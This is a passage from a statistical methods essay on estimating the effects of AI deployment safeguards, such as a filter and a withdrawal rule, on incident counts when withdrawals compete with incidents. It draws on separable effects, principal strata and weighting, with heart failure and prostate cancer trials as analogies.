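Without the pull rule, the filter's separable effect equals its controlled direct effect, but only because nothing else ends a deployment in this example. Suppose that half of all contracts, regardless of risk, expire at the end of month 6. The expected count without the pull rule is then 4.32, and the filter lowers it to 2.16, so its separable effect is also 2.16. The controlled direct effect is still 2.88, because it is calculated as if the expired contracts had continued. For this reason, *Causal treatment effect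 decompositions with time-to-event outcomes under competing events* (2026) holds that the controlled direct effect has no meaning within the separable framework, which never removes the competing event.

Janvin and colleagues simulated a version of their trial in which blood pressure drugs cause dizzy spells that lead to fatal falls, while aspirin protects the heart. In the two arms that an investigator would observe, the harm and the protection partly offset each other. Survival was best when residents stopped the blood pressure drugs and kept taking aspirin, one of the two combinations missing from the trial. With 1,000 simulated residents in each arm, their method found this using data from only the two observed arms. They built the simulation to meet every assumption the method needs, so the result shows that the method can work but doesn't establish that it will work on real records.

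The weak point of separable effects in medicine is the need to split a treatment into parts that act separately. Statins, for example, lower cholesterol, which may protect against both dementia and death. To separate these effects, Stensrud and colleagues had to imagine a surgically implanted device that carries cholesterol past the small vessels of the brain. They maintain that the effects are well defined if the split is possible in principle, but concede that such a convoluted split makes it hard to judge whether the assumptions behind an estimate are true.

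*Model-Assisted Causal Inference for the Treatment Effect on Recurrent Events* applies the method to heart pumps. It compares how much gastrointestinal bleeding results from pumps that support the left side of the heart and pumps that support both sides, given that patients with the second type tend to die sooner. A surgeon cannot implant the part of a pump that affects bleeding without the part that affects survival. The paper treats the two parts as a conceptual device, since an exact split is not always available in practice.

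A filter and a pull rule need no such device, because a developer can switch on either one without the other. Separable effects may therefore suit AI safeguards better than they suit most drugs. They fit less well when a single change affects both the incident rate and withdrawal. For example, retraining a model to refuse more requests may both lower the incident rate and drive customers away, and the developer can't produce one effect without the other.

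### When incidents trigger the withdrawal

The filter's separable effect is "direct", meaning that it does not involve withdrawal, only under an *isolation* condition. Janvin and colleagues require that no causal path lead from $A_Y$ to the competing event. A second condition requires that $A_D$ affect the recurrent event only through the competing event. Under *full isolation*, when both conditions are true, the $A_Y$ effect is purely direct and the $A_D$ effect is purely indirect. The running example meets both conditions because the developer pulls deployments on a fixed date according to their risk level, and the filter doesn't change the date or the risk level.

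The nursing-home trial probably fails the first condition. Blood pressure drugs can cause a dizzy spell that leads to a fatal fall, and a resident who has died can't have any more spells. The drugs therefore affect the number of spells partly by causing deaths.

The condition is looser for events that can happen only once. *Generalized interpretation and identification of separable effects in competing event settings* (Stensrud, Hernán and colleagues, 2020) allows a path to the competing event that passes through the event of interest. A patient can have a first kidney injury only once, so a later death can't change whether it happened. Recurrent events need the stricter condition because a death after the third dizzy spell, for example, prevents a fourth.

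Any policy that withdraws a deployment because of its incidents creates the same loop. If a rule ends a deployment at its third incident, a high-risk deployment has three incidents without the filter and almost always three with it, though they take longer to happen with the filter.

| High-risk deployments, withdrawn at the third incident | Expected incidents | Expected months in service | True rate per month | Average deployment rate per month |
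|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 3 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Filter | 3 | 3 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The filter gives high-risk customers twice as much service for the same number of incidents, so an analyst who compared only the counts would wrongly conclude that it does nothing for them. The average deployment rate is too high in both rows because, as before, some deployments reach their third incident very quickly. If the developer withdraws deployments at the $n$th incident, for any $n$ above 1, the average rate is $n/(n-1)$ times the true rate, or 1.5 times for $n=3$. The error cancels in the ratio, so the filter still appears to halve the rate, but a hospital that took 3.0 as its expected number of incidents per month would overestimate it by 50%.

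Low-risk deployments seldom reach a third incident, so the filter still cuts their incident count nearly in half, from 1.16 to 0.60. Across all deployments the count falls from 1.53 to 1.08, or 29%. This 29% reduction is a separable effect, and the developer would see it after adding the filter to the third-incident rule. It isn't a direct effect, because it combines fewer incidents per month with more months in which incidents can occur.

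The developer can isolate the filter's effect again by changing what the withdrawal rule counts. If the filter works only by blocking incidents that would otherwise have happened, and it logs each block, the rule could withdraw a deployment after its third *attempted* incident, blocked or not. The filter would then no longer influence when a deployment ends. A high-risk deployment would average 1.5 incidents instead of 3, and the overall count would fall by half, from 1.53 to 0.76. The drawback is that the developer would withdraw many deployments that had caused little harm.

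Under this version of the rule, each deployment with the filter leaves service on the date it would have left without the filter. The resulting comparison is the *natural direct effect* from mediation theory. Stensrud, Hernán and colleagues reject it for patients because no one can observe when a treated patient would have died without treatment. For deployments, the corresponding date is observable if the rule counts blocked attempts and the filter doesn't change what users ask for.

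The heart pump study presents its result as a direct effect on bleeding, separate from survival, but its introduction reports that repeated bleeding is associated with higher mortality. If bleeding causes some of those deaths, the pump affects bleeding partly through deaths, as in the nursing home, and "direct" is too strong. The study doesn't discuss this problem.

Isolation can also fail through routes other than incidents. A filter that refuses harmless requests may annoy customers into cancelling, which leads to withdrawal without any incident. The pull rule may also lower incident rates while deployments are still running, because customers who know that a third incident will end their service may supervise the model more closely.

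Stensrud, Hernán and colleagues analyze a medical case with a similar structure, a trial of intensive blood pressure treatment in which the outcome is kidney injury. They split the treatment into a part that acts on receptors in the kidneys and a remainder that lowers blood pressure throughout the body. Low blood pressure can injure the kidneys and can also affect survival, so the remainder influences kidney injury both directly and by changing who lives. The receptor part affects kidney injury only directly. They call this *partial isolation*.

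Without isolation, the analyst loses an interpretation of the separable effects. *Encoding and inference on separable effects for sustained treatments* (2025) says that the effects can still be estimated, and that researchers usually rely on their knowledge of the subject to judge whether isolation holds. *Causal mediation analysis for a time-to-event endpoint* (2026) extends the framework to several types of event, with one part of the treatment for each. A developer could use this extension to treat its own withdrawals and its customers' cancellations as separate competing events, which would at least show whether an irritating filter was causing customers to leave.

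### Deployments that stay in service either way

The remaining approach leaves both the measure and the withdrawals alone and restricts the comparison to certain deployments. The *principal stratum effect* compares

$$E[Y^{a=1} \mid D^{a=0}=0,\, D^{a=1}=0] \quad\text{with}\quad E[Y^{a=0} \mid D^{a=0}=0,\, D^{a=1}=0],$$

where $D^a$ is 1 if the deployment would be withdrawn by month 12 under measure $a$. The condition after the bar picks out deployments that would stay in service under either measure. In medicine the group is called the always-survivors, and the effect is often the *survivor average causal effect*.

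When the pull rule is compared with no measure, this group is the low-risk deployments. They average 1.2 incidents a year with or without the rule, so its average effect on them is zero.

Comparing whichever deployments are running would give a very different answer. In month 6, deployments in service average 0.1 incidents under the pull rule and 0.48 with no measure, but this apparent 79% improvement arises entirely because the pull rule has removed high-risk deployments. Young and colleagues warn of the same error when comparing hazards, which are rates among people who have not yet had an event. The principal stratum effect avoids this error by comparing the same deployments under both conditions.

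Measured against no measure at all, the effects for the running example are as follows.

| Incidents averted per deployment | Total effect | Controlled direct effect | Principal stratum effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 2.88 | 2.88 | 2.88 |
| Pull rule | 3.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 4.68 | 2.88 | 0.60 |

In the last column, the filter averts 2.88 incidents on its own but only 0.60 when combined with the pull rule. When the filter is used alone, every deployment stays in service and so belongs to the group. Adding the pull rule shrinks the group to the low-risk deployments. The effect therefore excludes the fifth of deployments that cause five sixths of the incidents, which also account for most of the incidents the filter averts. *Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time* (2026) warns more generally that the survivors may differ a great deal from the population that entered the study.

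The group of deployments that would still be in service both with and without the filter also changes with the date. Under the third-incident rule, and assuming the filter never causes an incident, high-risk deployments make up 20% of this group at launch, about 14% after one month, and 1.5% after three. *Principal stratification with recurrent events truncated by a terminal event* (2025) deals with this by using two dates, one to define the group and another to end the event count. An analyst could then follow one fixed group over time, but would still have to justify the choice of the first date.

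The more serious objection is that no one knows who is in the group. *Implementing the principal stratum strategy for intercurrent events with survival outcomes* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a tutorial whose authors include several statisticians from the US Food and Drug Administration. It describes this strategy as the most challenging of the five for drug trials, because it defines effects on groups that researchers can't observe. Janvin and colleagues conclude that it is unclear what decision such an effect could inform.

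An extra assumption makes always-survivors easier to identify. *Causal Inference with Truncation-by-Death and Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) compares an aggressive and a conservative transplant treatment, and assumes that no patient would survive the conservative one but die under the aggressive one. Every survivor in the conservative arm is then an always-survivor, while the survivors in the aggressive arm also include patients whom that treatment saved. *Bayesian inference for cluster-randomized trials with multivariate outcomes* (2025) uses the same reasoning and describes separating these two groups as the crucial step.

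A pull rule nearly guarantees the assumption because it only removes deployments, so any deployment still running under the rule would also be running without it. In the other arm, the developer can run the rule without acting on it and record which deployments it would have pulled at the end of month 3. The two arms operate in the same way until that date, so the record is exact. Doctors can't similarly record which surviving patients would have died under the other treatment.

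This advantage depends on the withdrawal following a written rule, so it disappears when a manager decides case by case or a customer leaves out of frustration. It is also weaker when the safeguard changes the incidents that the rule counts. The developer would have to replay an unfiltered deployment's logged requests through the filter to learn whether it would have reached its third incident with the filter on, and a replay can't show how users would have reworded refused requests.

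There is little reason to estimate the effect among always-survivors when the outcome is an incident count. Researchers turned to this effect mainly for outcomes that are undefined after death, whereas incident counts are still defined after a model is withdrawn. The effect is more useful for a question like whether a filter makes a hospital's consultation notes less accurate. If the filter also changes which hospitals keep the model, comparing all the notes written with the filter against all those written without it would compare different sets of hospitals. Restricting the comparison to hospitals that would keep the model in both cases removes that difference, but researchers must still identify those hospitals.

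## What must be assumed to estimate each effect

The effects in the running example were easy to calculate because its incident rates are invented. A real developer has only logs, and each deployment's logs record only what happened under the measure it received. To estimate an effect from them, an analyst must make assumptions about outcomes that nobody observed. Medical statisticians sort most of these assumptions into exchangeability, positivity and consistency.

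*Exchangeability* means that the groups in a comparison would have had the same average number of incidents under the same safety measure. If cautious hospitals choose the filter and careless ones don't, comparing them mixes the filter's effect with the effect of the hospitals' habits. Random assignment prevents this at launch, but it doesn't prevent bias from deployments dropping out of the data later. So the analyst also has to assume that, among deployments with the same recorded history, those that drop out would have had as many further incidents as those that stay.

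*Positivity* means that every kind of deployment has some chance of receiving each measure and of staying in the data. If the developer never lets a hospital run without the filter, logs from law firms without the filter won't show what would happen at a hospital without it.

*Consistency* means that the logged outcome is the one that the measure, as the analyst describes it, would produce. It fails when the description is vague, such as "no withdrawal" with no explanation of how to stop customers from cancelling. *Doubly robust estimation of while-alive estimands in individually-randomized and cluster-randomized trials* also requires that participants not affect one another. Displacement can violate this requirement. If a hospital loses its installation and sends its doctors to use a partner hospital's, the partner's incident count depends on the first hospital's withdrawal.

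### Withdrawals and missing logs

For Young and colleagues, a withdrawal counts as censoring for the controlled direct effect but not for the total effect, while missing logs count as censoring for both. For the total effect, a deployment's record is complete once it is withdrawn, so later gaps in the logs don't affect it. If a customer's logs end on the day of the withdrawal, the analyst should therefore code a withdrawal rather than a loss of data.

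Exchangeability and positivity must hold for every kind of censoring. To estimate the total effect, deployments with missing logs must resemble those with complete logs. To estimate the controlled direct effect, withdrawn deployments must also resemble those still running, but operators often withdraw a deployment because it is worse. With random assignment and complete logs, an analyst can estimate the total effect by comparing average counts.

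Janvin and colleagues caution that when data are missing because patients dropped out of a study, an estimate based on those who remain describes a world in which everyone stays in the study and keeps any extra care it provides. Similarly, if a developer patches only the deployments that send it logs, its estimate will describe a world in which all customers send logs and get the patches.

| Effect | What must be comparable, given the record | What must have some chance of happening | Further requirement |
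|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Groups at launch; deployments with and without missing logs | Each measure; complete logs | None |
| Controlled direct effect | The same, plus withdrawn and running deployments | The same, plus staying in service | A clear way to prevent withdrawal |
| Separable effects, from two groups | As for the total effect | The same histories under both measures | Conditions linking the two parts of the package |
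| Principal stratum effect | As for the total effect | As for the total effect | An assumption about who would stay in service under both measures |

Janvin and colleagues point out that no real-world experiment could refute the independence assumptions usually made for the last row, because they relate what would happen to a deployment under one measure to what would happen to the same deployment under the other. *Principal stratification with recurrent events truncated by a terminal event* addresses this with a sensitivity analysis that shows how the answer changes as these assumptions vary.

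### Projecting the count without withdrawal

Suppose the developer applies the pull rule and wants to know how many incidents the same deployments would have had if it had left them all running. A simple method is to take the average incident rate among deployments in service each month and add up the 12 months. That rate is 0.48 for the first three months and 0.1 for the other nine, when only low-risk deployments remain:

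$$3 \times 0.48 + 9 \times 0.1 = 2.34.$$

The true answer is 5.76. The method treats withdrawals as unrelated to risk, so it applies the low-risk rate to the missing high-risk deployments. An analyst who compared the resulting estimate of 2.34 with the 5.76 incidents in a group with no measure would conclude that the pull rule would avert 3.42 incidents per deployment if there were no withdrawals, when in fact it would have no effect.

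If the developer withdraws only half of the high-risk deployments, chosen at random, at the end of month 3, then 10 high-risk and 80 low-risk ones remain out of every 100 deployments, with an average rate of 0.311 a month. The projection rises to 4.24, which is still too low because high-risk deployments have fallen from a fifth to a ninth of those in service.

The analyst can correct this by counting each remaining high-risk deployment twice, once for itself and once for a similar deployment that the developer withdrew. The weighted group again has 20 high-risk and 80 low-risk deployments, its average rate is 0.48, and the projection is 5.76.

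This is *inverse probability weighting*. A high-risk deployment had a one-half chance of staying in service, so it gets a weight of 1 divided by one half. A low-risk deployment was certain to stay, so its weight is 1. Let $\Delta Y_k$ be the number of incidents in month $k$, and let $D_k$ be 1 if the deployment has left service before that month begins. For a single measure with complete logs, the formula in Janvin and colleagues reduces to

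$$E[\Delta Y_k^{\bar d=0}] = E\!\left[\frac{I(D_k=0)}{\prod_{j=1}^{k} P(D_j=0 \mid D_{j-1}=0,\ \text{history})}\;\Delta Y_k\right].$$

The term $I(D_k=0)$ keeps only deployments still in service. The product below it is the chance that a deployment with that history would have stayed in service so far. Adding the results for all 12 months gives the projected count. The full formula also divides by the chance of receiving the measure and the chance of having complete logs.

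Young and colleagues describe an alternative to weighting, the *g-formula*, which predicts incidents for each kind of deployment and then averages these predictions over the original mix of deployments. It gives the same 5.76 in the example. With real data, the g-formula generally requires good models of incidents and of how each deployment's circumstances change, whereas weighting requires good models only of withdrawals and missing logs.

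### Unrecorded causes of withdrawal

Weighting works here because the analyst knows which deployments are high-risk. Suppose instead that nobody has recorded which ones are. The developer assigns the filter at random to half of its deployments. At the end of month 3, its managers respond to customers' phone complaints by withdrawing half of the high-risk deployments without the filter and a quarter of those with it.

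| Incidents per deployment | No filter | Filter | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual count over the year | 3.96 | 2.43 | 39% |
| Unweighted projection without withdrawal | 4.24 | 2.52 | 41% |
| True count without withdrawal | 5.76 | 2.88 | 50% |

The risk level now affects both incidents and withdrawals, and the analyst can't see it. The top row is still a sound estimate of the total effect because random assignment gave both groups the same share of high-risk deployments, and the count includes every deployment, including those withdrawn. The projection misses the controlled direct effect because the filter kept more high-risk deployments running, which makes the filtered group look worse.

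The assumption can be demanding, as it was in a prostate cancer trial that Young and colleagues reanalysed. Among 125 patients on high-dose estrogen, 26 died of prostate cancer and 63 of other causes, compared with 35 and 54 among 127 patients on placebo. The available data described patients' activity, age, haemoglobin and history of cardiovascular disease only at the start. To estimate the direct effect on cancer deaths, the analysts had to assume that no later change in a patient's health was linked to both kinds of death. They say such assumptions are often implausible. A developer that recorded only each customer's industry and size at launch would have to make a similar assumption about everything that happened to the customer afterwards.

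An analyst needs to record enough to account for whatever links withdrawal to risk, but not every cause of incidents. Suppose the developer withdraws a random half of the deployments with three or more incidents by the end of month 3. Doubling the weight of the other half recovers 5.76, even if nobody learns which deployments are high-risk, because chance alone decided which deployments with the same logged count stayed.

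### Rules with no exceptions

A written rule therefore helps with exchangeability if the logs record everything it depends on. But if the developer applies the rule without exception, positivity fails. Under the original pull rule, a high-risk deployment has no chance of being in service in month 4, so its weight would be 1 divided by 0. No high-risk deployments remain to count more heavily, and adding customers to the study wouldn't help.

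Young and colleagues describe a similar problem with infections that patients catch in hospital. Discharge is a competing event, because a patient who has gone home can't catch an infection on the ward. A study estimating how many infections would occur if nobody were discharged would need some fully recovered patients to stay, but hospitals send nearly all of them home.

Unlike the total effect, the controlled direct effect requires data on what withdrawn deployments would have done. Those data are missing, so they have to come from another source.

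**Random exceptions** are the most reliable source. The developer can exempt some high-risk deployments from the rule by lottery, but each one left running causes an average of 18 more incidents over the remaining nine months. The table shows this trade-off for 100 deployments, 20 of them high-risk. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the projected count, assuming incidents arrive independently at the stated rates.

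| High-risk deployments left running | Weight on each | Additional incidents | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 360 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 2 | 180 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 10 | 36 | 0.62 |
| 0 | Undefined | 0 | No estimate |

Exempting two deployments instead of ten avoids 144 incidents but doubles the standard error. Real high-risk deployments also differ from one another, so two of them would represent the other 18 less well than these figures suggest.

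Using **delays** in withdrawal is less disruptive because they happen anyway. If staff take until the end of month 4 to withdraw some deployments, the analyst can use those deployments to see what high-risk customers experience in month 4. The analyst must assume that the delay is unrelated to risk after accounting for the logged history, which is doubtful if staff deal with the worst cases first. Delays also provide no data on the months after the longest delay ends.

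If another group in the same study has no withdrawal rule, the incident rates of its high-risk deployments can stand in for the months lost to withdrawal. This assumes that the rule doesn't change how customers behave while their deployments are running, so the result can't be used as evidence that the rule has no direct effect.

**A model** of incident rates needs no additional deployments, but it has to extrapolate. In the running example, a model that projects the first three months forward at a constant rate gives the right count. In the earlier variation where high-risk deployments have 4 incidents a month at first and 1.33 after month 3, the same model gives a count of 10.56, but the true count is still 5.76. No data from the pulled deployments could reveal this error.

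### Combining incidents from one group with withdrawals from another

Estimating separable effects requires the counts under the filter alone and under the pull rule alone, but a trial that compares the full package with no measure provides neither. The analyst can estimate these counts by combining incident rates from one group with withdrawal probabilities from the other, if what Janvin and colleagues call the *dismissible component conditions* hold.

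For a deployment in service with a given record, incidents in the next month may depend on the filter but must not depend on whether the pull rule is in force, and whether the deployment leaves service may depend on the pull rule but must not depend on the filter. If the record includes other factors that change over time, such as the number of refused requests, the analyst must be able to divide them into those that respond directly only to the filter and those that respond directly only to the pull rule.

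These conditions allow the filter to influence withdrawal through anything in the record. An analyst can estimate the filter's separable effect even under the third-incident rule, because two deployments with the same number of incidents face the same decision whether or not they have the filter. Under that rule, the separable effect is not a direct effect. The conditions fail if customers cancel because the filter's refusals annoy them and nobody logs those refusals, though logging them may fix the problem.

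The conditions can fail even under random assignment if a common cause goes unrecorded. If nobody records risk levels or earlier incidents, the pull rule will appear to lower the incident rate in service, as it did in the month 6 comparison of running deployments.

Positivity also limits which separable effects an analyst can estimate from the two groups. Suppose the analyst has recorded risk levels and wants the count under the pull rule alone. The analyst weights each incident in the group with no measure by the deployment's chance of still being in service under the rule, divided by its chance without the rule. Incidents in high-risk deployments get a weight of 1 for the first three months and 0 afterward, and those in low-risk deployments always get 1. The weighted count is 2.16, which is correct. Comparing it with the package's count of 1.08 gives the filter's effect when the rule is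 in place.

The filter's effect without the pull rule can't be estimated from this trial, because no one ran a filtered high-risk deployment after month 3. The weight for those months would again require dividing by zero. A developer that intends to keep the rule can therefore learn what it needs by comparing the two groups, but one considering replacing the rule with the filter can't.

The developer could also randomly assign all four combinations. Janvin and colleagues observe that, with no loss to follow-up, simple comparisons between the groups would then suffice, without the dismissible component conditions. Stensrud and colleagues consider being able to run this experiment later an advantage of separable effects, because it lets researchers check an estimate made from two groups. However, the developer would have to keep high-risk deployments in service in two of the four groups.

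### Why ratios of hazards mislead

Many studies of events over time report a *hazard ratio*, which compares hazards (event rates among those still at risk) under two treatments. According to Young and colleagues, this ratio generally isn't a causal effect, even in a perfectly randomised trial, because earlier effects of the treatment help determine who is still at risk.

In the first three months, the incident rate with the filter was half the rate without it. From month 4, deployments in service averaged 0.20 incidents a month with the filter and 0.31 without it, a ratio of 0.64. The filter still halves the rate in every deployment, but it looks weaker because the filtered group has more high-risk deployments left. The managers who responded to phone complaints created this imbalance.

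The same thing can happen without any withdrawals. In the running example, if incidents arrive independently, the ratio of the filtered to the unfiltered hazard of a first incident is 0.50 at launch, about 0.82 after six weeks, and close to 0.50 again by month 6. High-risk deployments without the filter have their first incident sooner, so they leave the comparison faster than high-risk deployments with it.

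Restricting the comparison to deployments with the same incident history can make it worse. Among deployments with exactly two incidents by the end of month 3, about 25% of those without the filter are high-risk, compared with 85% of those with it, because a low-risk deployment with the filter seldom has two incidents so soon. The filtered deployments then average 0.86 incidents in the next month and the unfiltered ones 0.58, so the filter appears to raise the incident rate by about half. Janvin and colleagues give the general reason, which is that a contrast that conditions on past events compares different groups of individuals.

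Hazards are still useful for estimating the probability of an event by a set date. Martinussen and Stensrud model one hazard for the event of interest and another for the competing event, then combine them into that probability. It covers everyone who entered the study, so comparing it between treatments can have a causal meaning.

### The standard estimators and their successors

Two pairs of statisticians, Cook and Lawless in 1997 and Ghosh and Lin in 2000, developed the usual estimators for repeated events that end with death. R-universe's *Recurrent events*, a guide to a statistics package, gives their formula for the mean count by time $t$:

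$$\mu(t) = \int_0^t S(u)\,dR(u).$$

$S(u)$ is the share of subjects still alive at time $u$, and $dR(u)$ is the event rate among them at that moment. For the pull rule this gives $3 \times 0.48 + 9 \times 0.8 \times 0.1 = 2.16$, the count that the total effect uses. Leaving out $S(u)$ gives the *cumulative rate*, which is the faulty projection of 2.34. Janvin and colleagues report that Cook and Lawless interpreted the cumulative rate as an expected count only where the recurrent event is independent of the competing one. An analyst who codes withdrawals as ordinary censoring in the software will get the cumulative rate.

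Ghosh and Lin later added a regression model for the mean count, which also targets the total effect. It assumes that the ratio between the mean counts under two measures stays the same over time. This holds for the filter, whose mean count is always half the count under no measure. The pull rule's ratio is 1 until month 3, 0.58 at month 6 and 0.375 at month 12, so a single number would describe it badly. *Pseudo-Likelihood Regression for the Marginal Rate of Recurrent Events* (2026) cites a medical trial, COMPANION, in which a 2009 reanalysis using the Ghosh–Lin model reversed an earlier conclusion. The paper's own method keeps subjects in the calculation after the terminal event and treats them as unable to have more events. The developer would likewise keep pulled deployments in the denominator.

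*Joint frailty models* account for unrecorded risk by giving each subject a hidden multiplier, the frailty, which raises or lowers both its event rate and its death rate. They estimate a treatment's effect on the event rate at a given frailty while the subject is alive. For AI, this would be a safety measure's effect on the incident rate of a deployment with a given hidden risk while it is in service. An analyst can extend such a model to a world without withdrawals, but beyond month 3 the figures for high-risk deployments would depend on the model's assumed form and carry the dangers of extrapolation.

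Some newer methods are designed to give more precise estimates from incomplete records. A deployment with ten incidents before its logs stop would probably have had many more, and the older estimators make little use of this. In R-universe's guide, a correction based on each subject's past events reduced the standard error of the mean count by about 1% at day 1,000 and by 59% at day 5,000, when far fewer subjects were still under observation. The guide used one simulated data set of 200 subjects with very different event rates. *Efficient estimation of regression models for recurrent events* (2026) also uses past events to recover lost information, in a regression model for the mean count. Neither method needs an assumption about how incidents and withdrawals depend on each other, because both target the total effect.

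Ragni and colleagues found that the most precise estimator of the average deployment rate would require modelling how each patient's event rate depends on that patient's history, which they consider impractical for recurrent events. Their simpler estimator, for randomised trials, requires correct models only of treatment assignment and missing data.

*Model-Assisted Causal Inference for the Treatment Effect on Recurrent Events* offers a test for separable effects. In the paper's simulations, the test kept false positives under control when event rates changed over time. It relies on a proportional rate model, which adds an assumption about how the treatment changes the event rate.

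Martinussen and Stensrud's estimator, which applies only to events that can happen once, uses models of the event, the competing event (here, withdrawal) and treatment assignment. With complete data, it remains valid if any two of the three models are correct. A developer that assigns measures at random and withdraws deployments by a written rule knows the assignment and withdrawal models exactly. If the other conditions hold, including positivity, an error in its incident model would not bias the estimate in a large sample.

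## What randomised and controlled studies show

The choice between these effects matters more in practice when a treatment strongly affects the competing event. In Val-HeFT, a large trial in chronic heart failure, the treatment barely affected that event.

### Equal deaths in a heart failure trial

In *A randomized trial of the angiotensin-receptor blocker valsartan in chronic heart failure*, Cohn and Tognoni (2001) randomly assigned 5,010 patients to take either valsartan, a drug that blocks the hormone angiotensin, or a placebo on top of their usual treatment. Overall mortality was similar in the two groups. The risk of a combined outcome, death or a serious worsening of heart failure, was 13% lower with valsartan, mainly because fewer patients went into hospital.

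The original analysis counted only each patient's first admission for heart failure. Akacha and colleagues later counted all such admissions and found 1,189 among the 2,499 patients on placebo and 922 among the 2,511 on valsartan. The table gives their counts per 100 patients.

| Per 100 patients | Placebo | Valsartan | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one admission | 24.8 | 21.4 | 0.86 |
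| Admissions | 47.6 | 36.7 | 0.77 |
| Cardiovascular deaths | 16.8 | 17.0 | 1.01 |
| Admissions plus cardiovascular deaths | 64.3 | 53.7 | 0.83 |

The second row is a crude estimate of the total effect. Patients in the two groups spent about the same time alive, so the ratio of pooled rates should also be close to 0.77. Every method that Akacha and colleagues tried for the pooled rate favoured valsartan. The composite in the last row has a ratio closer to 1 only because it adds about 17 deaths per 100 patients to both groups, and the difference between the groups is still about 11 events per 100 patients.

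Deaths can't explain why the valsartan group had fewer admissions. It had 267 fewer admissions than the placebo group and 8 more cardiovascular deaths (427 versus 419), so each extra death would have had to prevent about 33 admissions, but no patient in the trial had more than 12.

However, different kinds of patients can die even when the number of deaths is equal. EMA notes that valsartan raised mortality among patients already taking both an ACE inhibitor and a beta blocker, and lowered it among the others. Cohn and Tognoni found this pattern in a post hoc analysis, and a later trial did not reproduce it. Which AI deployments are withdrawn matters too, even when the number is the same. In the running example, withdrawing a random fifth of deployments at the end of month 3 would leave 4.90 incidents per deployment, while the pull rule withdraws the same number and leaves 2.16.

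Counting repeat admissions made valsartan look more effective. It lowered the share of patients with any admission by 14%, but reduced admissions after the first by about a third. Akacha and colleagues found a similar gap in a trial of 60 patients with multiple sclerosis, where the drug aciclovir cut the relapse rate by 33% but the hazard of a first relapse by only 10%, though neither of these reductions was statistically significant.

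However, repeat events don't always add evidence. Hazewinkel et al. (2025), in *Re-Evaluating Recurrent Events in Heart Failure Trials*, found that the risks of readmission and cardiovascular death rise sharply just after an admission. Two standard models for repeated events ignore this clustering, and analyses of the first event alone tended to give the strongest evidence. Incidents in an AI deployment could cluster in the same way. If one fault caused ten incidents in a day, they would provide much less evidence about a safeguard than ten incidents in ten separate deployments.

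The definition of an event also affected the result. Cohn and Tognoni report that 455 patients on placebo and 346 on valsartan were hospitalised for heart failure, whereas the later counts imply 621 and 537. The two analyses probably used different criteria for an admission. The reduction is 24% by the first figures and 14% by the second, a larger difference than deaths could have caused in this trial.

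### Longer survival with exercise

In HF-ACTION, another heart failure trial, investigators randomly assigned patients to exercise training or usual care. Ragni and colleagues reanalysed data from the roughly 500 patients in each group whose heart failure came from poor blood supply to the heart. Exercise seems to have helped them live longer, with a hazard ratio for death of 0.72 (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 1.01).

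| By 3.9 years | Usual care | Exercise | p-value of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions per patient, any cause | 2.55 | 2.37 | 0.50 |
| Average years alive | 3.46 | 3.58 | 0.04 |
| Pooled rate per year | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.32 |

Patients who live longer have more time to be ill, so the plain count may understate the effect of exercise. Dividing the count by time alive changes little, because time alive differs by only 3.6% between the groups. However, the average of patients' individual rates was significantly lower with exercise at some of the dates Ragni and colleagues tested, especially after two years. They conclude that doctors should prefer exercise.

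That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it, which comes from one of three ways of comparing admissions, at only some of the dates compared, in one subgroup of the trial. Early deaths may also have skewed the individual rates. A patient who has one admission and dies after a month has a rate of 12 a year, and the EMA notes that admissions tend to cluster shortly before death. If exercise only postponed that patient's death, the same admission would be divided by a longer time and the average rate would fall, even though exercise had prevented no admissions.

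Extreme rates are probably not the whole explanation. The worked example in *While Alive estimands for Recurrent Events* uses a different subset of HF-ACTION patients. The difference between the groups in that example remains significant (p = 0.04) after a cube-root transformation of each patient's rate to reduce the influence of extreme values.

The pooled rate can also mislead when a treatment prolongs life. EMA reviewed simulated trials of 4,350 patients, all perfectly randomised, in which a drug cut the rate of cardiovascular death by 40% but had no effect on the admission rate. One standard method estimated on average that the drug raised admissions by 12%, and it gave false positives in 25% of the trials instead of the intended 5%.

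Choosing the rate after seeing the results would make false findings more likely, but analysts can use simulations to choose it in advance. Ragni and colleagues simulated trials of 1,000 patients modelled on HF-ACTION. When the patients with the most admissions were also likely to die early, the average individual rate detected the treatment's effect in 71% of trials and the pooled rate in 64%. When the two risks were unrelated, the average rate detected it in 69% and the pooled rate in 71%. Operators who withdraw their worst deployments create the first situation, which favours the average rate. However, if they withdraw deployments because of the incidents themselves, the average rate has the bias described earlier for the third-incident rule.

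### More deaths from other causes with estrogen

The prostate cancer trial that Young and colleagues reanalysed had the opposite problem, because more patients on high-dose estrogen than on placebo died of other causes. Fewer of them died of the cancer, but perhaps only because heart disease killed some of them first.

Stensrud and colleagues used separable effects to study this. Doctors think the drug, diethylstilbestrol, slows the cancer by suppressing testosterone and causes cardiovascular deaths by increasing clotting factors. Stensrud and colleagues therefore imagined a drug with the first action but not the second. Some real treatments come close, such as surgical castration, which stops testosterone production without raising cardiovascular risk.

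| Treatment | Estimated 3-year risk of death from prostate cancer | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 21% | 15% to 28% |
| Diethylstilbestrol | 14% | 8% to 20% |
| Imagined drug, without the effect on other deaths | 15% | 9% to 21% |

Of the 7-point total reduction, 6 points come from the drug's action on the cancer and 1 point from patients dying of something else first. A second estimation method gives slightly higher risks but the same 1 point from other deaths.

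A rough calculation shows why the share is so small. About 8 more patients in every 100 died of other causes on estrogen than on placebo. At the placebo group's risk of 21%, fewer than 2 of those 8 would have died of prostate cancer within three years. A competing event lowers the count only by the number of events that the people it removes would otherwise have had. In contrast, the pull rule withdraws a fifth of deployments but eliminates almost two thirds of incidents, because it removes the deployments that would have had the most incidents.

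The trial is weak evidence about estrogen because these two groups had only 252 patients in total and the confidence intervals are wide. The analysis also adjusts only for patients' health at the start. Death from prostate cancer happens once, so the trial can't show how well the method works for repeated events.

### A cohort study of AI agents

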